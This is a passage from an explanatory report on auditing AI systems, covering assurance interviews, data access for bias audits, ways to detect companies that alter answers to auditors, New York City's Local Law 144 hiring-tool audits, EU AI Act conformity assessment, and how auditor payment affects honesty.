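Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to make such interviews systematic. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) call their method "assurance" because it is meant to run throughout a system's development and help the organisation improve. They associate audits, by contrast, with finding fault afterwards.

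The assessor interviews managers, developers, users and the people affected by the system, and collects data, code and test results. A grid describes good practice at every stage, from the decision to build the system to its monitoring in use. For each topic, the assessor grades both the process and its outcome on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". If the CV tool's developers had consulted recruiters carefully but still built something that did not fit recruiters' work, the process would get a high grade and the outcome a low one. In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings, including one for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge.

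Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that a large company had built to tag business documents and then abandoned, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The company built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, and one interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

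A statistical test of either tool would probably have missed these problems. The interviews also had gaps. Staff had left both projects, and some who remained struggled to recall early decisions. The researchers did not interview the people affected in either case.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance reviewed the method and mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes with it, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts. They also used the first trial to design the grid, then graded the same system with it. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. The findings may still be right, but two trials by the method's inventors are weak evidence of how it would work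 for others.

The most important limitation is that the researchers did not collect the tools' data, performance figures or documentation in either trial. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty outsiders have in getting such material. As a result, the researchers tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes.

### Why the data stay out of reach

The organisation under audit usually decides what to share. Zaccour and colleagues list the reasons organisations give for refusing, including privacy, trade secrets and the risk that people will learn to game the system. Some organisations threaten legal action. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ended an investigation of Instagram under pressure from Meta, which owns Instagram.

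Governments can be just as secretive. The Dutch government refused a technical audit of its welfare-fraud system SyRI, and the British government dropped a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 without releasing more information about it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this does not help auditors of a CV tool.

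Privacy is the most serious of these reasons, because testing for bias requires sensitive personal data. Organisations can try to protect people by sharing fewer records, removing fields or adding noise. Zaccour and colleagues tested how this affects audits. They trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which of 221,702 people in New York had public health insurance. They audited each model with complete data, then again with degraded data.

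The first problem was that small samples could be misleading about which group a model disadvantaged. In one test, the true gap between black and white parolees was 7 percentage points, but the gap was reversed in a quarter of the samples of 500 people and in more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000.

Missing information could be worse because it is harder to notice. Removing one important field before running the model could make a large disparity seem to disappear, and an auditor who does not know which fields a model uses cannot tell that one is missing. When the researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important fields, only 72% of the estimates stayed within the original margin of error. Estimates based on synthetic records understated every real disparity.

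Totals with added noise did much better. At a privacy setting of ε = 0.5, the noise typically changes a count by about 2. If the CV tool selected 1,600 of 4,000 women, that would change the selection rate by only 0.05 percentage points, but in a group of 20 applicants it would change the rate by 10 points. In the experiments, an auditor using this setting was unlikely to get the direction of a disparity wrong, even with 1,000 people. Many estimates of its size were well off, though, partly because the sample was small.

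Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations routinely publish noisy totals, and that auditors also get access to individual records under safeguards. This seems sensible for the CV tool. Anyone could use the totals to spot a gap between men and women, but an auditor would need the records to find out that career breaks caused it.

### When the company knows it is under audit

A query-based audit shows how an AI system behaves in practice only if the company answers the auditor with the system it uses for everyone else. A company that knows which questions come from the auditor could answer those differently and leave its product unchanged. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of these audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice therefore depends on the company not doing this.

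*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example that did not involve a model. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, partly so that regulators can look for fraud. In 2025, Reuters reported that the company had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used and repeatedly run the same searches to delete scam advertisements before the regulators could find them. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than ordinary users did.

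Fairness audits are especially vulnerable to false answers because they often depend on a small difference between two rates. Suppose the CV tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the auditor allows a gap of 5 percentage points. False answers for five of the 200 applicants would be enough for the tool to pass.

Discrepancies can also have innocent causes. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, and companies have given researchers faulty data by mistake. An auditor who finds a discrepancy has reason to ask for an explanation but has not proved deceit.

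### Detecting altered answers

The simplest defence is to include questions to which the auditor already knows the tool's real answers. An employer might have run some of the same CVs through the tool earlier, as an ordinary customer. If the company alters *m* of its *n* answers and cannot recognise the auditor's *k* check questions, the probability that at least one of them exposes it is about

1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

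If five of 200 answers are false, the chance that 20 check questions reveal at least one of them is about 40%. With 50 check questions, it is 72%. The chance is lower if the company can recognise some of the check questions.

If nobody can supply the tool's real answers, the auditor can compare the answers it gives during the audit with independent records of the correct decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) works out when this can detect false answers. The auditor must keep the records secret, because a company that knew them could always choose answers that looked both fair and honest. The records must also contain some unfairness. If they are perfectly fair, false answers that make the tool look fairer also bring it closer to the records, so they raise no suspicion.

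The team tested this on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. A company could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups before the auditor could detect it. Asking more questions solved the problem in only one of the four cases studied, a model that recognised whether people were smiling. Good models rarely give different answers about a smile, so false answers stand out. They are harder to spot in tasks where even models that haven't been manipulated make many mistakes, because they look like ordinary errors. The CV tool almost certainly has this problem, since experienced recruiters often disagree about who is suitable.

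Godinot and colleagues propose a newer defence that hides from the company which cases the auditor is checking. The auditor and the company first agree on a long list of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then sends an encrypted request for some of the answers. The company's computer processes the request together with the whole list, so it can return the requested answers without the company learning which ones they are. Each request takes less than four seconds, even for an eight-gigabyte file.

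A company that cannot see which answers count has to falsify more of them to be reasonably sure of passing. Godinot and colleagues calculated that, for records of criminal defendants, this raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90%, assuming the company wants to hide half of a racial gap and the auditor has 50 check questions. For a model that classifies hateful posts in different languages, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was tiny and the smallest group made up 8% of the list.

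These results come from formulas, not from an attempt to deceive a real auditor. They also assume a cautious company that removes the whole gap from the long list, even though removing half would bring it just to the limit. A company that removed only half would run no greater risk of detection than in an ordinary audit, but it would fail about half the time. Hiding the questions therefore helps in either case, though it is not always better at exposing a lie. The protocol also does not help if the agreed list differs from the applicants the tool evaluates in practice.

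A company could also answer the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that the auditor can repeat its questions, so the new model must give the same answers to avoid detection. It can still behave differently on everything else, which is a good reason to include new questions in every repeat audit.

Researchers have developed tests of whether a language model service is running the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a set of answers from the service with a set from the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor sends each question once to the service and several times to a trusted copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among the copy's. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely,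 so an uneven spread of ranks over many questions suggests that the service is running a different model.

A service might save money by switching models for only a small share of requests, which is harder to detect than switching for all of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case and also allows for legitimate differences in how companies run the same model, which could look like cheating in a comparison with a single copy. An employer could use such a test if the CV tool's maker claimed to use a particular model with public weights. If the maker had trained its own model and kept the weights secret, the employer would have no trusted copy for comparison.

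All these methods assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that colludes with an auditor. Cryptographic proofs do not solve this, because they cannot confirm that the auditor entered the tool's real answers. Several auditors could pool their results and use the median, so that one false report has little influence. This works less well when the auditors test different populations, because an honest result from an unusual group of applicants can look as suspicious as a false one.

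## New York City's mandatory bias audits

Auditors depend heavily on what a company is willing to share, so one remedy is to make audits compulsory. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144. Employers must also publish the results, so researchers and state auditors have been able to examine how the law works in practice.

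### What employers have to do

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). According to its *Notice of Adoption* (2023), the department published two drafts of the rules and held a hearing on each. It adopted the final rules in April 2023.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates at least 10 business days in advance that they will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The law places no duties on the companies that make the software, mainly because few of them are in the city's jurisdiction.

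The law covers software that produces a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations in which DCWP considers this to be the case:

1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
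3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had led to.

Suppose two employers both give the CV tool's score 40% of the weight when they choose whom to interview. One divides the remaining 60% equally between a written test and years of experience, so the score counts for more than either of them and the law applies. The other gives all 60% to the written test, which then outweighs the score, so it needs no audit.

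For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected. For a tool that scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor uses these shares to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and must state how many applicants are missing from the calculation because their sex or ethnicity is unknown.

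The law does not require a tool to reach any particular impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An applicant can ask for a different procedure, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

Publicity was supposed to be enough, because applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would press vendors for better ones. An employer that skips the audit or the notice risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. The law does not specify whether each applicant counts as a separate violation.

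### Looking for the audits

About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job applicant would (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have sent the notice by email. Some may never have heard of the law, or may have done the audit and judged it safer not to publish. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers therefore can't calculate how many employers fail to comply, although they can count those that visibly do.

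Employers have a good reason not to publish audit results. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fine. This incentive also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright's team collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the level set by the four-fifths rule. Most of the tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results may have withheld them.

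In interviews between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues asked 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law why there were so few audits (*Auditing Work*, 2024). They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors who did find clients had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. People also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors played.

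Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, but fewer than half of the people they approached took part, and some auditors with published audits declined. Some of the researchers also belonged to organisations that had commented on the draft rules, so they had a stake in the subject. But the rules support the point about scope, because an employer can avoid them by giving another factor more weight than the tool.

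### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study, *Auditing the Audits*. The city keeps no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching websites. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting the results for one tool and one kind of position as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although the law does not cover all such software.

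The researchers could find the next annual audit, due in 2024, for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers or auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single low ratio puts an audit in this group, and Wright's reports contained about 30 ratios each, so this result is not necessarily much worse than Wright's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Some low ratios may be chance results in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

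Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. The rules require them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The rules let auditors pool such records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers usually could not tell how many were included. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these seemed to share results from the same underlying analyses. This may well be legal, but a pooled audit does not show the ratio at the cut-off a particular employer uses and, as with the pymetrics data, can hide adverse impact in individual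 jobs.

Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The rules define test data only as data that is not historical. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not test the tool at all. If every group's scores come from the same function, the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. In another case the test data gave every group the same selection rate. For the remaining 9% of reports, the researchers could not tell what kind of data the auditor had used.

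### How missing data can turn a pass into a fail

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group nobody knows. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere in the range

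*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the highest group's published rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the CV tool selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio would be 0.90. The table shows what the ratio might have been if the auditor had known the sex of those 100.

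| The 100 unknown applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45.0% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 37.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 54.2% | 50.0% | 1.08 |
| 50 women, all rejected, and 50 men, half selected | 40.9% | 50.0% | 0.82 |
| 55 women, all rejected, and 45 men, all selected | 40.5% | 54.1% | 0.75 |

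Under the least favourable assumption, 63 unknown applicants, about 6% of the total, would be enough to push the ratio below 0.8. For a very small group, the range is too wide to be useful. If the tool selected 4 of 10 known Native Hawaiian applicants, another 100 applicants had not stated their ethnicity, and the highest selection rate was 50%, the ratio for Native Hawaiian applicants could be anything from 0.07 to 1.89.

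Of the impact ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could do this calculation, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Many results might still have been failures, but the calculation gives no reason to think that most of those were.

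Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish such ranges, along with the selection rate of applicants who did not state their group. Knowing that rate would sometimes narrow the range, but not always. In the last row of the table, the tool selected 45% of these applicants, the same share as of the known women, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.75.

Some auditors and vendors made incautious claims. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the demographic group of the vast majority of applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had reported a failure. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

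### How the city enforced it

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not a specialist in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had received few complaints. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that there were two during the period that state auditors later examined.

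Those auditors worked for the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. In December 2025 the Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement, which it called "ineffective". The lack of complaints was partly due to complaints not reaching DCWP. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place, as DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

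DCWP had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had published the results. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such checks or sought the help available from the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, and nobody was checking those that hadn't.

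DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renewed their audits. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found. Relying on complaints makes little sense for this law, because an applicant who has received no notice usually has no idea that a tool was involved. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.)

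Samuel Levine, who had a reputation for aggressive enforcement as head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the City Council in March, lists many cases on delivery workers' pay, shift scheduling and illegal fees. When he testified again in May, the proposed budget had raised the department's authorised staff from 484 to 561, the most it has ever had. Levine did not mention Local Law 144 in either testimony. The compliance notices that DCWP (2026) sent to more than 270 businesses in February were part of "Fee Free February", a campaign against predatory employment agencies. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains how to complain but lists no enforcement actions.

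This may be about to change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. A month later, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP. The department may also be investigating employers without having announced it. But even one fine would be stronger evidence of enforcement than a bigger staff and a stated priority.

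### Which problems another law could avoid

New York could have avoided some of these problems by writing the law differently. If the law covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer claims to give the score, both employers in the earlier example would need an audit. It could require audits to use real applicants' records, or at least set a standard for test data. It could also make employers file each audit with the regulator before using the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, with every version kept public. The regulator would then notice when an employer failed to renew.

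A register would not reveal employers that never filed. To find them, the regulator would need something like a yearly statement from every large employer on whether it uses software to rank applicants and, if so, why it thinks it is exempt. Vendors have much of the data that auditors need, and a state or country could also place duties on them, which a city can hardly do.

Other problems would arise under almost any audit law. Applicants may not want to state their ethnicity, and forcing them to would make the data more complete but intrude on their privacy. Small employers will never have enough applicants of their own for a precise result. Publishing a bad result will always invite lawsuits. A legislature could protect employers that publish honestly from those lawsuits, but applicants harmed by the tool would then lose a remedy.

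New York chose not to set a pass mark for its bias audits. A stricter law could set one, but its drafters would face the same questions about fairness that have delayed the European standards. New York left those questions open, which let it start collecting results years earlier.

### What publication made possible

Those results are the best argument for the law. Employers rarely volunteer the impact ratios of the software they use, but Gerchick and colleagues put the figures from 116 audits into a dataset that anyone can download. Without the requirement to publish audits, they could not have discovered that an auditor had used random numbers. The disclosures also helped the state auditors show how badly the city was enforcing the law. The 32 companies they used to test DCWP came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team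 work.

Whether the law has helped applicants is much less clear. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Later audits have not settled this, since Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed from one year's audit to the next.

Other American lawmakers have so far regulated these tools differently. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell employees when they use AI. Unlike New York's law, the Illinois law addresses discriminatory outcomes directly, but it does not require an audit. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's but keeps only the notices, which Wright's students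 had found even less often than the audits. Connecticut's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will have a reason to test their tools but no duty to publish the results.

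## Who does the checking and who pays

Employers in New York City must use an independent auditor for their hiring tools, but they or their vendors choose the auditor and pay the fee. One of these auditors has no failing result that researchers could find. Perhaps all its clients had good tools, but an auditor that kept its clients by pleasing them would have the same record. This arrangement can affect results even without bribery, because a bias audit involves many small decisions, such as which groups to leave out and how to treat missing data, and the auditor who makes them usually hopes to get next year's contract.

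### The AI Act's two routes

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of the CV tool will assess the tool itself. The Act calls this internal control, and it has three steps:

1. The maker checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements on risk, data, accuracy, human oversight and so on.
3. It confirms that it designed the tool, and will monitor it after sale, in the way the documentation describes.

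The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The assessment is first-party, meaning the maker does it, so a CV tool can carry the CE mark without any certificate.

In the other route, a notified body reviews the provider's quality management and documentation. It can also examine the training and test data and run its own tests. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model.

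| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring, exam marking and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same, but a public authority acts as the notified body |
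| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often a notified body |

The missing standards increase the demand for assessors and leave them without agreed tests. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, so if the duties began today, every maker of face-recognition software would need a notified body. So would a company selling emotion-recognition software, which the Act groups with biometrics, as Autischer and colleagues point out.

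The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the assessment of CV tools to their makers. For some biometric systems, it put the Commission in charge of any third-party assessment, although notified bodies still do the work. Under the Omnibus, a notified body that assesses an AI medical device must now also assess the maker's quality management under the AI Act. The Omnibus also makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. But a manufacturer can avoid one by following harmonised standards only if those standards, or common specifications, also cover all the technical requirements for the AI.

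The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to CV tools, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### A shortage of assessors

*Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish and maintain a list of the notified bodies for AI. That list is probably still empty or very short. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote after the political deal on the Omnibus that designation could start only once the EU and its member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess AI medical devices before the duties begin in August 2028, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks.

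Some of the delay is at national level. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, considered it clear which authorities were responsible in 9 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house of parliament only in July, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026). TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, called on the government to quickly set up the process for designating notified bodies.

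As a stopgap, bodies already notified under product laws may assess the AI in those products if their earlier designation covered independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The article sets only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear what a body may do if its application is still pending.

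### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

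About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept picking and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented number most benefits the client. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

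Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence is a poor explanation for their less truthful reports under the old one. When the plant was the customer, a strict auditor could lose the contract to a more lenient one. Honest auditors therefore had to give up income, and competition made the problem worse.

Plants with the new kind of audit also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. They had good reason to respond because the regulator could close them down. A New York employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 faces no such threat under the audit law.

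The experiment introduced random assignment, pooled fees and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The regulator found the results convincing enough to introduce random assignment in its own scheme in 2015.

### Which websites bought a privacy seal

Plants in Gujarat had to be audited, but when certification is voluntary, the companies that apply may not be the best ones. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman studied more than half a million websites, some of which carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. He judged them by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and spyware. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

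SiteAdvisor did not measure exactly what the seal covered, since a site could publish a privacy policy, follow it and still send spam. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, and in that sense it was misleading. The difference between sites with and without the seal remained when Edelman compared only the more complex commercial sites.

To illustrate this mechanism, suppose there are 100 good CV tools and 20 bad ones on the market. Makers of good tools often have a reputation already, so only 20 of them apply for a certificate, while 16 makers of bad tools apply because they need one. If the certifier passes all the good tools and 12 of the bad ones, 12 of the 32 certified tools are bad, or 38%. Of the 88 tools without a certificate, only 8 are bad, or 9%. The certifier would have to reject more than three-quarters of the bad applicants before a certified tool became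 a safer choice than one picked at random from the whole market.

A certifier can therefore do some checking and still issue a certificate that buyers should treat as a warning. Stricter requirements help. Edelman found no such problem with a rival seal that asked more of applicants, issued by the Better Business Bureau, an American business organisation.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised for companies holding its seals. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

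Nobody appears to have repeated Edelman's comparison for AI certificates. Voluntary schemes such as ISO/IEC 42001 and CertifAIEd could have the same self-selection problem, although it shrinks when a large customer demands the certificate from all its suppliers. A legal duty on every seller to be certified would remove the self-selection, but certifiers would still want to please their clients.

### What a certifier owes the public

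Several hundred thousand women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the design and the company's quality system. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, until French inspectors discovered this in 2010. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but did not inspect its business records or examine the implants. It has maintained that PIP deceived it too. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

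Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. In her case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, and left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

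National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and one in Paris found it negligent in 2021.

A duty that begins only when suspicious evidence turns up gives a certifier little reason to look for any. If TÜV Rheinland had compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants PIP sold, it might have noticed that the figures did not match. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An auditor who judges the CV tool from documents its maker selected is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was, and could check them carefully without learning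 that the maker sells a different model.

### Whether the remedies would work for AI

Licensing is the most common remedy, and it can keep out auditors who lack the skills. The AI Act requires notified bodies to employ staff who understand AI and to be independent of the providers they assess. But a licence doesn't make an auditor any less dependent on the client's next fee, and Gujarat's auditors and PIP's certifier all had official approval.

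Random assignment would suit New York's bias audits well, because every auditor has to do much the same calculation. The city could keep a list of auditors and draw one for each employer. Random assignment would be harder for a full assessment of an AI system, since the auditor drawn might know a lot about medical images and nothing about hiring. Also, if only three bodies were competent to assess a particular kind of system, each could expect to be assigned the same client about one time in three.

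The EU has moved partway toward central payment for a small class of systems, mainly biometric systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission is responsible for the third-party assessment of these systems and has a notified body carry it out on its behalf. The Commission can immediately take the work away from the body if it does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body has to satisfy the Commission to keep getting work.

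Someone who would suffer from an inaccurate audit could hire the auditor instead. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now ask for evidence from AI audits and similar checks, and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. An insurer that would have to pay claims against the CV tool has good reason to want an accurate audit. It would care less about harms that rarely lead to a claim, and most applicants never find out why a tool rejected them.

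Re-checks may be the most promising remedy for software. If a company keeps a copy of its CV tool and the applications it scored, an auditor can run the same test again at any time, whereas an engineer re-checking a chimney reading has to return while the plant is running in similar conditions. Re-checking has already worked in New York, where state auditors found many potential violations that the city had missed.

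The penalty for a false pass also has to be large enough to outweigh what the auditor would lose by failing the client. Suppose an auditor would lose €100,000 in future fees by failing a client, and an authority re-checks one audit in ten. The penalty then has to exceed €1 million if re-checks expose every false pass, or €2 million if they expose only half. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for notified bodies that breach their duties. New York's audit law fines employers but not their auditors.

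Making assessors liable to the people harmed would probably work less well. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but a rejected job applicant would have to show that the hiring tool was biased, that a careful assessor would have noticed, and that the applicant would have got the job without the bias. The women with PIP implants could at least prove what their implants contained. Very strict liability could also drive assessors out of a market that already has too few.

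A public register of approved assessors, like the Commission's list, shows who may do the work but not how strict they are. A register of every assessment, including failures, would be more useful because buyers could spot an assessor that had passed 200 clients in a row. Assessors would have to enter each job when it starts; otherwise, a client facing a bad result could cancel and leave no record. Even then, a perfect pass rate might only mean that clients fix faults before the final report. The AI Act requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for clients to shop around for a lenient body, but it does not require them to publish pass rates.

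### The case for letting makers check themselves

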